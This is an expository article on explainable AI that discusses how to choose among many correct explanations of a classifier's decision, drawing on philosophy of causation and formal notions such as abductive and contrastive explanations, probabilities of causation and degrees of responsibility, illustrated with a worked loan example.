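# Choosing which explanation to present: necessity, sufficiency, minimality, generality and anomaly

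## Why do explanations have to be selected?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of computer science that tries to give people reasons for the outputs of AI systems. Much of it deals with classifiers, which are functions that take a description of something and assign it a class. For example, a classifier might mark a loan application as grant or refuse, or an image as spider or beetle. The description consists of features, which are properties of the input, such as whether the applicant rents a home. An instance is one complete input, with a value for every feature. In most of this work, explaining a decision means naming some of the instance's features so that a person can see why the classifier gave this class and not another.

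A single decision usually has many explanations, all of which can be correct, but a person can take in only a few. The designer of an explanation system therefore has to choose which ones to present, and some computer scientists have looked for criteria in philosophy and psychology.

### How many correct explanations a decision can have

*On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) uses a toy classifier that decides whether an orchid is a Cattleya. It checks up to four features: fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers, and sympodial growth (growth by successive side shoots). If a plant has all four, the answer is yes. One could explain this answer by listing all four features, since the classifier checked them all, but fragrant flowers and sympodial growth are enough to guarantee a yes, whatever the other two features are. Having one or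 two leaves, large flowers and sympodial growth also guarantees it. Removing any feature from either set would lose the guarantee. Audemard and colleagues call such a set a sufficient reason; it is also commonly called an abductive explanation.

Audemard and colleagues proved that a decision made by a decision tree can have exponentially many sufficient reasons relative to the size of the tree and the instance, even if only the shortest reasons are kept. Decision trees chain simple questions together, and computer scientists usually count them among the easiest models to interpret. For one image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the researchers counted 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons. These are not all slight variants of each other. Two that the paper prints side by side differ on many pixels, so someone who computes only one reason learns rather little about the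 rest.

Some of this surplus is avoidable. The guarantee behind a sufficient reason holds over the whole feature space, meaning every instance that one can write down, whether or not it ever occurs. For loan applications, the feature space may include a nineteen-year-old with thirty years of credit history. A data set contains only the instances that somebody has recorded. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that ignoring dependencies between features can make the number of redundant explanations explode. It defines explanations that respect these constraints and can be generated from either the whole feature space or a sample such as a data set. This shortens the list of explanations but does not remove the need to choose among them. Both orchid explanations would remain, since no constraint links the four features in that example.

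### The causes that people leave out

Philosophers faced the same problem long before classifiers existed, but they were choosing among causes rather than features. Peter Lipton's *Making a Difference* starts with a fire caused by both a spark and oxygen. Normally only the spark explains the fire, and the problem is to say why the oxygen doesn't.

One tradition treats our preference for selected explanations as a quirk. John Stuart Mill noticed that people leave out necessary conditions and mention the one that "completes the tale", and he thought the habit "capricious", as Hilton (1991) recounts in *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation*. David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, held that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history, which leaves open what information to provide. Elsewhere he declined to discuss the principles by which people single out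 "the" cause, and called them principles of "invidious discrimination". If Mill and Lewis were right, the way people select explanations would give a programmer little to imitate.

The psychological evidence now goes against them. In *What Explains Causal Selection?*, James Woodward reviews experiments in which people rate or choose among several causes of an outcome. He finds regular patterns that often serve a recognisable purpose, such as pointing to the cause on which it would be best to intervene. But he thinks people sometimes select causes that they should not, given the goals they plausibly have. These patterns can therefore be imitated, but they are not good simply because people follow them.

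Tim Miller's long survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) brought this literature into computer science. Miller reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is. He drew four main findings from the literature. First, people ask why one thing happened rather than another. Second, they select one or two causes from a very large number, and certain biases affect their choice. Third, causes serve them better than statistics, and the likeliest explanation is not always the best one for them. Fourth, explanation is social, in that the explainer fits it to what the other person seems to believe already.

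Miller illustrates selection with a story that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote for an experiment. In the story, a Mr Jones drives through a yellow light on his way home and dies in a collision with a truck whose teenage driver had taken drugs. Although the story is only a few paragraphs long, Denis Hilton's diagram of its causal chain contains over 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant to the accident. People who explain the accident mention only a few. Miller concludes that a system that extracts and displays the causal chain behind a decision has not yet explained anything to a lay user. It has done the attribution, which is often the easier part in AI because the causes can be read from the model.

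### Fact and foil

According to Miller, people get from 30 causes to a few mostly by comparison. Someone who asks why P happened usually wants to know why P happened rather than some Q, often one they had expected. P is the fact and Q is the foil. The foil is frequently unstated. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may mean "rather than leave it shut" or "rather than turn on the air conditioning". "She was hot" answers the first question but not the second, because being hot was also a reason to turn on the air conditioning.

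Two people can also explain the same event differently without disagreeing, because they have different foils in mind. In a case Lipton borrows from the legal theorists Hart and Honoré, a peasant in India explains a famine by the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization explains it by the government's failure to stock reserves of food. On Lipton's reading, the peasant is comparing this year with other years and the official is comparing India with other countries. Hilton adds that both speakers presuppose whatever the fact and the foil have in common, and leave it in the background. For example, if someone asks why the United States dropped the atomic bomb on Japan rather than defeat it by conventional means, nobody replies that the two countries were at war, because they would have been at war in either case.

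Lipton turned this into a test in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990). Under his Difference Condition, an explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q. Suppose Smith has paresis, a disease that can follow untreated syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones has paresis, provided that Jones never had syphilis. If Jones had it too, Smith's syphilis is still a cause of his paresis, but it doesn't explain why he has paresis and Jones does not.

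Lewis had proposed a weaker test, which requires only a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil if the foil had occurred. Lipton objects that this test is too weak. Smith's syphilis would not have caused paresis in Jones, so it passes the test even when both men had syphilis, but in that case it doesn't explain why only Smith developed paresis.

Hesslow had reached a similar view in the 1980s, and Miller remarks that Lipton seems not to have known of it. In Hesslow's version an explanation relates an object *a*, a reference class *R* of comparison objects, and a property *E* that *a* has and the members of *R* lack. Where Lipton compares causal histories, Hesslow compares objects property by property, and this suits classifiers rather well, since to a classifier an instance is nothing more than a list of properties. Miller applies it to an imaginary system that sorts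 images of arthropods by a deliberately simple set of features:

| | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

Suppose the system labels one image a fly and another a beetle. The fly's six legs don't explain the difference in labels, because the beetle also has six. The explanation is that the fly has five eyes and the beetle has two, which is the only difference between them in this table. If the foil is a bee instead, the number of eyes doesn't distinguish them, because a bee also has five, so the explanation has to mention the stinger or the wings.

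When there are several causal differences between fact and foil, the Difference Condition does not settle which to cite, or whether to cite them all. Lipton observed that there is seldom just one such difference in real life, and he left open what an explanation requires in such cases. Hesslow preferred the explanation that brings out the most differences, but that is hard to reconcile with the wish for a short one.

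The foil can also be too vague to help. When a person asks only "Why P?", the default is to read the question as "Why P rather than not-P?", and Miller reports Lipton's argument that answering this amounts to giving all the causes of P. To use contrast, a system therefore has to ask its user for a more specific foil or guess one. Some philosophers doubt that every why-question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber, for example, think that people ask some questions purely out of curiosity about how a fact came about. Gijsbers argues that the two sides have no substantial disagreement once it is clear that any actual explanation explains only a limited set of contrasts. Selecting an explanation doesn't require settling this dispute. A specific foil, when there is one, shortens the list of candidates but may still leave several.

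### A list of further criteria

What should decide among those that remain? Ashlin Iser (2024), in *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery*, a position paper from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, proposes a list of criteria taken from the social sciences. Contrast comes first, as it does for Miller. The others, with the authors on whom Iser leans, are these:

- *Necessity and sufficiency.* Prefer causes without which the outcome would not have come about, and causes that are enough to bring it about (Lipton's 1990 paper).
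- *Minimality.* Prefer shorter explanations (Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence, from 1989, and a 2006 paper by Woodward).
- *Generality.* Prefer explanations that apply to many situations over those that fit only one (Thagard and Woodward again).
- *Anomaly.* Prefer explanations that cite unusual events (Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski, 1986).
- *Probability.* Be wary of the most probable explanation, because the listener is often presumed to know it already (Hilton, in a paper of 1996).

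Iser wants to reduce an exponential number of explanations to "a digestible set" by defining the criteria formally and having an automated solver search for the explanations that best meet them. Iser also complains that the existing literature has many overlapping notions, some with misleading names. The paper proposes a research programme and reports no experiments, either with a solver or with people.

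That matters because the list rests on research that was mostly about how people explain accidents, illnesses and each other's behaviour. The researchers it names all appear in Miller's survey too. It is a further assumption that the same preferences will serve someone looking at a classifier's output. When Miller wrote, he knew of no study that had used human biases to select explanations from a set of causes.

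The criteria also need different information. Examining the classifier alone can settle whether a set of features guarantees a decision, but determining whether a feature is unusual requires information about the population. Iser therefore defines generality and anomaly over a data set. Generality is a preference for conditions that explain the most data points, and anomaly is a preference for those that explain the fewest, so no condition can do well on both.

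### The loan example

The invented classifier below is small enough for a reader to check every explanation by hand, but it still has more correct explanations than an applicant would want to hear.

A bank refuses a loan if the loan is unsecured (U), meaning that the borrower pledges no property against it, and if in addition the applicant either has heavy debts (D) or has a short credit history (S) together with at least one of two other properties: renting a home (R) or a recent bankruptcy (B). In symbols, the bank refuses when

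U and (D or (S and (R or B))).

One applicant has all five properties, and the bank refuses the loan. With five yes-or-no features the feature space contains 2⁵ = 32 instances. The bank's data set contains 1,000 past applicants, this one included, distributed as follows:

| Properties | Applicants who have them |
| --- | --- |
| U | 900 |
| U and D | 120 |
| U, S and R | 300 |
| U, S and B | 5 |
| B | 10 |
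| All five | 1 |

The rows overlap, and an applicant in one of them may have other properties besides.

Three combinations of features each guarantee the refusal, and each would no longer do so if any feature were removed: the unsecured loan and heavy debts; the unsecured loan, short credit history and renting; and the unsecured loan, short credit history and bankruptcy. This applicant has all five features, so all three explanations are true.

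A foil gives only limited help here. "Why did you refuse me rather than lend to me?" narrows nothing, because the bank can only refuse or lend. Suppose instead that the applicant points to a neighbour who got an unsecured loan despite a short credit history, but who had no heavy debts, owned a home and had never gone bankrupt. The Difference Condition then rules out U and S but leaves the debts, the renting and the bankruptcy, any one of which would have been enough for the bank to refuse the neighbour too. If the applicant points to a cousin who pledged a car as security but shares the other four properties, the only difference is that the applicant asked for an unsecured loan.

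The choice of explanation can affect what an applicant does next. Someone who hears only about the debts may spend two years paying them off and then reapply on otherwise the same terms. If the other four properties still hold, the bank will refuse again, even though its explanation was true.

So the bank could cite the debts, the short credit history together with the renting, the bankruptcy (which only ten of its thousand applicants have had), or just the fact that the loan was unsecured. It has to decide which of these it should tell the applicant.

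## What makes an explanation sufficient or necessary?

Iser lists necessity and sufficiency together, but Lipton held that people prefer necessary causes, without which the outcome would not have happened, to causes that are merely sufficient for it. Miller illustrates this with an imaginary species of beetle whose wings grow longer than normal at certain temperatures if the beetle has either of two mutations, M1 or M2. Neither mutation works without the right temperature. If someone asks why one beetle has long wings and another doesn't, Miller thinks the temperature is a better answer than either mutation, because long wings require the right temperature but don't require M1 or M2 in particular. The temperature is supposedly the better answer even if we know that the long-winged beetle has M1.

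### Is temperature really the better answer?

Whether M1 is necessary depends on whether we are explaining long wings in general or one beetle's long wings. Every long-winged beetle of this species lived at the right temperature, but only some had M1, so only the temperature is necessary for long wings in general. But if a long-winged beetle had M1 and lacked M2, M1 was as necessary as the temperature, because without it the beetle's wings would have been normal. M1 is unnecessary only in a beetle that has both mutations.

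Which cause to cite also depends on the foil. If the other beetle has the same mutation but lived somewhere colder, the temperature is the only difference between them. If it lived in the same tank but lacks the mutation, Lipton's Difference Condition rules out the temperature and leaves the mutation. Miller's example doesn't specify which beetle the questioner has in mind.

What the listener already knows also matters. A keeper who set the thermostat learns nothing from the answer "the temperature". Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, makes a similar point about truisms, such as that sunlight warms rocks. People leave such a cause out of an answer because they assume that the listener already knows about it and must want something else, not because they deny that it is a cause. Lipton criticises older theories that identified causes with whatever was initially unknown. So the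 temperature is still a cause of the long wings when everybody knows about it, but there is little point in mentioning it.

This also weakens the remark that temperature is the preferred explanation even if we know that the mutation was M1. If the listener knows it too, temperature is the only new information, and a helpful speaker would mention it even if necessity played no role in the choice. A fair test needs a listener who knows neither cause. Miller cites no experiment on the beetle case.

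Miller reports Woodward's view that people like sufficient causes, which bring about the effect without help. If a third mutation, M3, lengthened the wings at any temperature, it would be a better explanation than the temperature plus M1. Lipton suggests that a sufficient condition appeals to us because it satisfies our desire to show that the thing "had to occur". But sufficient conditions are extremely hard to state outside idealised systems, and having one may not help. Suppose your car is belching black smoke and you have a complete list of conditions that together guarantee the smoke. Many of them also cause the engine to run at all, so removing one at random may just stop the car from starting.

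### Definitions for classifiers

Computer scientists define two kinds of explanation for a classifier's decision, one showing what guarantees the decision and one showing what would change it. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) sets out both. Let *v* be the instance, κ the classifier and *c* = κ(*v*) its decision. Let *x* be any instance in the feature space, and *vᵢ* the value of feature *i* in *v*.

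A set *A* of features is a weak abductive explanation, or weak AXp, if fixing those features at their values in *v* guarantees the decision whatever the other features are:

for every *x*: if *xᵢ* = *vᵢ* for all *i* in *A*, then κ(*x*) = *c*.

The set of all features always meets this condition, and adding features to a weak AXp never breaks the guarantee. Many weak AXps therefore include features that the guarantee doesn't need. An abductive explanation (AXp) is a weak AXp that loses the guarantee if any feature is removed. Both orchid explanations in the previous section were AXps.

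A set *B* is a weak contrastive explanation, or weak CXp, if some change to the features in *B* alters the decision while all the other features stay as they are:

there is an *x* such that *xᵢ* = *vᵢ* for all *i* outside *B*, and κ(*x*) ≠ *c*.

A contrastive explanation, or CXp, is a weak CXp with no smaller weak CXp inside it.

The first formula begins with "for every" and the second with "there is", so a CXp guarantees much less. If income is a CXp for a refused loan, the bank would have lent to the same applicant at some other income, but a slightly higher one might not be enough. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore propose a stricter kind of explanation that guarantees the change. It gives new values for some features and, where needed, lists others that must not change. Their toy classifier outputs 1 if *x₁* and *x₂* are both 1, or if *x₃* is 1. It outputs 0 for the instance (1, 0, 0),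 and {2} is a CXp. Setting *x₂* to 1 guarantees an output of 1 as long as *x₁* stays at 1, whatever the value of *x₃*.

### Why AXps and CXps determine each other

Each AXp is a minimal set that shares at least one feature with every CXp, and vice versa. "Minimal" means that no feature is superfluous. Mathematicians call this relationship minimal hitting-set duality.

Divide the features into a set *A* and the rest. Fixing *A* guarantees the decision exactly when no change to the rest can alter it. So *A* is a weak AXp exactly when the rest is not a weak CXp.

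Suppose that *A* shares no feature with some CXp. That CXp lies entirely outside *A*, so the decision can be altered without changing *A*, and *A* does not guarantee the decision. Conversely, if *A* does not guarantee the decision, then some change to the features outside *A* alters it, so those features contain a CXp, which shares no feature with *A*. The weak AXps are therefore the sets that share a feature with every CXp, and the AXps are the minimal ones among them. The same argument with the roles reversed shows that changing *B* can alter the decision exactly when *B* shares a feature with every AXp.

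Programs exploit this duality, since the explanations of one kind that they have already found narrow the search for the other kind.

### The refused loan

The bank in the loan example refuses when U and (D or (S and (R or B))), and the applicant has all five properties. The decision has three explanations of each kind:

| AXps | CXps |
| --- | --- |
| {U, D} | {U} |
| {U, S, R} | {D, S} |
| {U, S, B} | {D, B, R} |

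The CXps describe three ways the applicant could have got the loan: by pledging property; by having no heavy debts and a longer credit history; or by having no heavy debts, no recent bankruptcy and a home of their own. The set {D, S} illustrates the duality, since it shares D with the first AXp and S with the other two. Without S, it would have nothing in common with {U, S, R} or {U, S, B}, which is why paying off the debts is not enough. {U, D} guarantees the refusal but doesn't show the applicant what to change, and Lipton's car owner has the same problem.

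A feature is necessary if it belongs to every AXp, and here only U does. By the duality, a feature belongs to every AXp exactly when it forms a CXp by itself, so we can find all the necessary features by changing one feature at a time.

The unsecured loan plays the same role here as the temperature does in a beetle with both mutations. If a beetle has only M1, its long wings have a single AXp, consisting of the temperature and M1, so both are necessary. Likewise, if an applicant's only bad marks were the unsecured loan and the debts, {U, D} would be the only AXp and the debts would be necessary too. The formal definition therefore applies to a particular case, whereas Miller's argument for the temperature was about long wings in general.

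U is necessary, but it isn't a very satisfying explanation. Of the bank's 1,000 past applicants, 900 asked for unsecured loans, and the rule refuses at most 425 of them (120 + 300 + 5, with some overlap), so more than half of the applicants with this property got loans.

Necessity also depends on which instances one counts as possible. Consider a medical version of an example from Cooper and Amgoud. Suppose a classifier clears patients for a drug if and only if they are not pregnant, and it clears a man. Over the full feature space, which includes pregnant men, the only AXp is that the patient is not pregnant. If one excludes pregnant men as impossible, being a man also guarantees the decision. There are then two AXps with no feature in common, so "not pregnant" is no longer necessary, even though it is the only thing the classifier checks.

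### When removing a cause changes nothing

Some decisions have no necessary feature. Another of Cooper and Amgoud's classifiers outputs 1 if either of two features is 1. When both are 1, each is an AXp by itself and neither is necessary. This is called overdetermination, where several conditions are each enough for the outcome, so removing one doesn't change it. A system that reported only necessary features would report nothing in such cases.

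Lawyers have a similar difficulty with overdetermination. A common legal test of causation is whether the outcome would have happened without the supposed cause. Lipton notes that Hart and Honoré build their account of causes on this test but have to leave overdetermination aside.

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, try to repair the usual test for causation, by which something is a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. They describe a situation by variables, with equations for how each depends on the others. In their example, two arsonists drop lit matches in a dry forest. If it takes both matches to burn the forest down, the test works, because removing either match would save the forest. If one match is enough, the forest would still burn with either match removed, so the test wrongly implies that neither arsonist caused the fire.

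Their solution is to allow changes to other variables before removing the suspected cause. Suppose that the second match is unlit. The forest now burns if the first arsonist drops a match and survives otherwise, so the first arsonist is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the second. Roughly, *X* = *x* is a cause of an outcome φ if both are true and there is some setting *w* of other variables *W*, and some other value *x′*, such that

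φ holds when *X* = *x* and *W* = *w*, but fails when *X* = *x′* and *W* = *w*.

The full definition limits the choice of *W* and *w*. It also requires that a cause have no superfluous parts, so "dropped a match and sneezed" doesn't count as a cause.

*Beyond But-for Test* (Liu, Shao and Liao, 2026) adopts a stricter version, in which other variables may be held fixed only at their actual values. The second match was in fact lit, so we can't assume it was unlit when testing the first. Under this version, neither arsonist alone is a cause of the fire, but the two together are.

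In the loan example, all five properties are causes of the refusal under the original definition. Bankruptcy is a cause, for instance, because it would decide the outcome if the applicant had no debts and owned a home. Under the stricter version, the causes are U, D together with S, and D together with B and R, so bankruptcy is only part of a cause. These causes are the same as the CXps, because a CXp also leaves the other features at their actual values.

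### What the listener doesn't know yet

Halpern and Pearl don't think that every cause is an explanation. They define explanation relative to a listener, whose knowledge they represent by the set *K* of situations that the listener considers possible. *X* = *x* explains φ to this listener if it meets four conditions:

1. φ is true in every situation in *K*, so the listener takes the fact for granted.
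2. In every situation in *K* where *X* = *x* is true, it is a sufficient cause of φ. (A sufficient cause is a cause in the above sense, except that it may have idle parts.)
3. No smaller part of *X* = *x* meets condition 2.
4. *X* = *x* is true in some situations in *K* and false in others, so the listener doesn't already know it.

Suppose two arsonists each drop a lit match in a forest. If it takes both matches to burn the forest, and lightning or a campfire could also have started the fire, naming one arsonist is not enough. Halpern and Pearl remark that the listener would then ask about the accomplice. If one match is enough to burn the forest, naming either arsonist is enough.

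The fourth condition means that oxygen can't explain a fire to somebody who knows that oxygen was present, and the temperature can't explain the beetle's wings to the keeper who set it. A much bigger problem for Lipton's preference is that the temperature also can't explain the wings to a listener who doesn't know the temperature but knows how the wings depend on temperature and mutations. Once this listener sees the long wings, they can infer that the temperature was right. The right temperature is therefore present in every situation in *K* and fails condition 4. The same applies to any condition without which the outcome is impossible, so a cause that is necessary in this general sense never explains anything to a listener who understands the mechanism. In the beetle's case, the only thing worth telling such a listener is which mutation it had.

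Most loan applicants are in the opposite position. They know their debts and rent, but not the bank's rule. Halpern and Pearl have a more general definition for such listeners, in which an explanation can include part of the causal model. They borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors about a man who has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows about his job needs to be told how asbestos is linked to cancer, while someone who knows about the link needs to be told about his job. Similarly, the applicant already knows the loan was unsecured, but needs to be told that the bank refuses only unsecured loans. A preference for necessary causes makes more sense for this kind of listener.

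The second condition is also demanding. We would normally accept a holiday in the Canary Islands as an explanation of Victoria's tan. But if the listener thinks it possible that the islands were cloudy and that she went to a tanning salon, the holiday fails the condition unless we add that it was sunny. Halpern and Pearl call the holiday alone a partial explanation and measure its goodness by the probability that it was a sufficient cause, given that she went. If the listener is 90% sure it was sunny, the explanation has a goodness of 0.9.

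Miller later extended this definition to questions with a foil in *Contrastive Explanation*, which has the same main title as Lipton's paper. Miller distinguishes "Why P rather than Q?", where Q never happened, from "Why P but Q?", where both happened in different situations. An applicant who asks why the bank refused them but lent to their neighbour is asking the second kind.

A definition may not need to include all these conditions. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) starts by assuming only that "why" and "because" communicate relations of dependence. It argues that several features built into earlier formal accounts then emerge from the dynamics of conversation. The rule against telling people what they already know may be one of these, since it applies to informative talk of any kind.

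### Arguments instead of features

The same ideas apply to systems that weigh arguments. In abstract argumentation, a framework consists of some arguments, without their content, and a list of which attacks which. A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks all of that argument's attackers. A set is admissible if its members don't attack each other and it defends all of them. One can think of an admissible set as a position a reasoner could consistently hold.

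Borg and Bex (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*, use these notions to explain why a reasoner can accept a given argument A. A set is sufficient if its members are relevant to A, don't attack each other, and defend A against all its attackers. (An argument is relevant if it attacks or defends A, perhaps through other arguments.) A single argument is necessary if it is relevant and no admissible set contains A without it. One of their frameworks has seven arguments:

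- B attacks A.
- C and E both attack B.
- C and D attack each other.
- F attacks E.
- F and G attack each other.

To accept A, a reasoner has to counter B. C attacks B and can defend itself against D, so {C} is sufficient. E also attacks B but needs G to defend it against F, so {E, G} is sufficient too. Borg and Bex list E alone as sufficient, but this conflicts with their result that every sufficient set is admissible. Neither C nor E is necessary, since a reasoner can accept A with either one and without the other. D and F are each necessary for accepting B, and together they are sufficient, because only D attacks C and only F attacks E.

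Borg and Bex also explain why a reasoner doesn't accept an argument. They call another argument necessary for the rejection if deleting it from the framework would make the rejected argument acceptable. This is the "without it" test again, and it fails in the same way, since C, E and G are each sufficient for rejecting B but none of them is necessary.

Liu and colleagues use Halpern and Pearl's idea to deal with this kind of problem. They write an equation for each argument, under which it is accepted if all its attackers are rejected, rejected if at least one attacker is accepted, and undecided otherwise. They then change the status of one or more arguments, hold some others at their actual status, and recompute the rest. In their simplest case, two arguments each protect a third from its only attacker. Rejecting either protector alone doesn't change the third argument's status, but rejecting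 both does, so the pair is the cause.

Liu and colleagues also treat a harder case, in which one protector keeps a backup defence rejected. If one rejects the protector, the backup defends the protected argument, which is still accepted, so the protector seems to have contributed nothing. They therefore hold the backup at its actual status, "rejected". Rejecting the protector now leads to the protected argument being rejected too, so the protector is a cause. They prove that every cause under the old test is also a cause under theirs.

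Another option is to apply the word "necessary" to sets, as Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón (2025) do in *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* for arguments with numerical strengths. In their example, an agent prefers selling a commodity to buying it, by 4 to 2. Then an argument *a* for buying gets stronger, a new argument *d* weakens *a*, and a new argument *e* counts against selling. Buying now wins by 2 to 0. Either the change to *a* or the arrival of *e* would have ended selling's lead by itself. Kampik and colleagues call each sufficient and neither necessary, but they call {*a*, *e*} necessary as a set, because at least one of the two changes had to happen.

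"Sufficient" here means enough if nothing else changes, which is a weaker condition than in an AXp. If *a* and *d* change without *e*, selling leads again by 4 to 2. An AXp has to hold whatever values the other features take, and by that standard only *e* is sufficient. It would also be necessary, because undoing *e* alone puts selling back in the lead. Kampik and colleagues disagree that *e* is necessary, since *a* could have ended that lead without it. As with the beetle's M1, the answer depends on whether necessity concerns this particular case or every way of reaching the outcome.

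## How are necessity and sufficiency measured when they cannot be proved?

An AXp guarantees a decision over the entire feature space. This is easy to check for the bank's rule, which has only 32 instances. A classifier with a hundred yes-or-no features has about 10³⁰, and for many kinds of model no quick alternative to checking them all is known. The guarantee is also stricter than most people need. Suppose a set of features determines the decision in every case except a nineteen-year-old with thirty years of credit history. The set fails, and a program has to add more features to exclude an applicant who cannot exist.

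### Guarantees that allow exceptions

*On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) studies a weaker requirement. The explanation's recipient picks a threshold δ between 0 and 1. A set of feature values is a δ-sufficient reason if at least a fraction δ of all instances with those values get the same decision. When δ = 1, a δ-sufficient reason is a weak AXp.

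Fixing the unsecured loan and the short credit history, {U, S}, leaves eight combinations of the other three features, and the bank refuses in seven of them. The exception is an applicant with no heavy debts and no bankruptcy who owns a home. So {U, S} is sufficient to degree 7/8, although it is not an AXp.

This calculation treats all eight combinations as equally likely, but only ten of the bank's thousand applicants had gone bankrupt. If we give bankruptcy a probability of 1% and leave debts and renting at one half each, the degree falls to about 0.75. A degree of sufficiency always depends on the distribution we choose.

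For decision trees, the weaker requirement is harder to compute. To find an AXp, a program can start with all the features and drop them one at a time until it can drop no more. This works because adding a feature never breaks a guarantee, but it can lower the fraction that the weaker requirement depends on. In one example from Arenas and colleagues, with three features and δ = 5/8, the full set and the empty set both pass, but removing any single feature from the full set makes it fail. A program that drops one feature at a time would stop at the full set and never reach the empty one. Arenas and colleagues prove that no algorithm can find minimal δ-sufficient reasons for decision trees in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The problem is tractable for monotone trees. The bank's rule is monotone, since a further bad mark never turns a refusal into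 a loan.

For most models nobody can count all the instances, so the fraction has to be estimated from a sample. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes a program that does this for explanations in the form of rules, such as "if a review contains the words *not* and *bad*, the model will classify it as positive". To test this rule on the sentence "This movie is not bad", the program keeps those two words, replaces others with random words of the same part of speech, and records how often the model still predicts "positive". That share is an estimate of the rule's precision. The program builds a rule by repeatedly adding the condition that gives the highest estimated precision, and it keeps sampling until it can establish with high statistical confidence that the precision exceeds a threshold, usually 0.95.

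In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues checked these estimates. They trained small neural networks with binary weights on data sets about income, loans and reoffending. Such a network can be rewritten as a logical formula, so a program can approximately count the inputs that satisfy a rule and how many of those get the predicted class. Anchors had estimated the precision of its rules at about 0.99 on all three data sets. The precision calculated from the counts differed from these estimates by an average of 0.13 for loans, 0.25 for reoffending and 0.34 for income. When the researchers counted only inputs that differed from the original in at most half of the remaining features, the average differences were 0.08, 0.21 and 0.20, respectively.

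Narodytska and colleagues conclude that the estimates are often unrealistically high, but the two methods measure precision over different populations. For tables, Anchors keeps the features in the rule and copies the rest of the row from a real record, while the count weights every possible combination of feature values equally. A rule could therefore hold for 99% of realistic people and 65% of all conceivable ones, and both figures would be right. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from sampling error. Either way, an estimate of 0.99 is far from a near-guarantee over the feature space.

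### Pearl's probabilities of causation

All these fractions measure sufficiency. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave necessity a probability as well. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, set out the definitions for a possible cause *x* and an effect *y*:

- The *probability of necessity* is the chance that *y* would have been absent without *x*, given that both occurred.
- The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that *x* would have produced *y*, given that both were absent.

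Suppose *y* occurs whenever *a* or *b* does, where *a* and *b* are independent and *b* has a probability of 0.1. If *a* and *y* both occurred, the necessity of *a* is 0.9, because without *a*, *y* would still have occurred only if *b* was present. The sufficiency of *a* is 1, because adding *a* always produces *y*.

Now let *y* require both *a* and *b*. If *a* and *y* occurred, removing *a* would have prevented *y*, so the necessity is 1. If *a* and *y* were both absent, we learn nothing about *b*. Adding *a* would produce *y* only if *b* were present, so the sufficiency is 0.1.

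| | Necessity of *a* | Sufficiency of *a* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *y* = *a* or *b* | 0.9 | 1 |
| *y* = *a* and *b* | 1 | 0.1 |

This helps us choose which cause of Lipton's fire to cite. The fire needed both oxygen and a spark, so each has a necessity of 1, and necessity gives no reason to cite one over the other. The spark has the higher sufficiency. Where there is no fire, adding a spark would often start one because oxygen is nearly always present, but adding oxygen would seldom start one because sparks are rare.

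Outside toy examples, these probabilities are hard to determine because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. Suppose half the patients who take a drug in a trial recover, and so do half of those who don't take it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill without it and keep everyone else ill. The trial results would be the same in both cases, but for a patient who took the drug and recovered, the probability that the drug was necessary is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

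Tian and Pearl derive the tightest possible bounds for different kinds of data. If nothing else influences both the cause and the effect, and the cause never prevents the effect, the bounds shrink to exact values:

necessity = (P(*y* | *x*) − P(*y* | not *x*)) / P(*y* | *x*)

sufficiency = (P(*y* | *x*) − P(*y* | not *x*)) / (1 − P(*y* | not *x*))

For "*a* or *b*", the first formula gives (1 − 0.1)/1 = 0.9, as before. Without the assumption about prevention, it gives only a lower bound. The formula is useful in court, where judges have often held a defendant liable if exposure to a substance more than doubled the risk of a disease. The formula equals one half when the risk doubles, so if the risk more than doubles, the exposure was more likely than not necessary for the disease. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows the bounds further by using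 whatever researchers know of the causal structure.

With a classifier, one can edit the input and run the model again. For a loan applicant whose five features are all known, each feature's probability of necessity is therefore either 0 or 1. It is 1 for the unsecured loan, the only necessary feature, and 0 for the other four. Pearl's measure then reduces to the plain "without it" test, which fails when the outcome is overdetermined.

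### Responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, provide a measure that still makes distinctions in such cases. It builds on Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause, which allows changes to other variables before one removes the suspected cause. If A is a cause of B, its degree of responsibility is

1/(N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other changes after which B depends on A. Anything that isn't a cause has responsibility 0. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each supporter was decisive, so N is 0 and each has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other supporters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each has responsibility 1/6.

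The measure ranks all five of the loan applicant's properties:

| Property | Changes that make it decisive | Responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsecured loan (U) | none | 1 |
| Heavy debts (D) | longer credit history | 1/2 |
| Short credit history (S) | no heavy debts | 1/2 |
| Renting (R) | no heavy debts, no bankruptcy | 1/3 |
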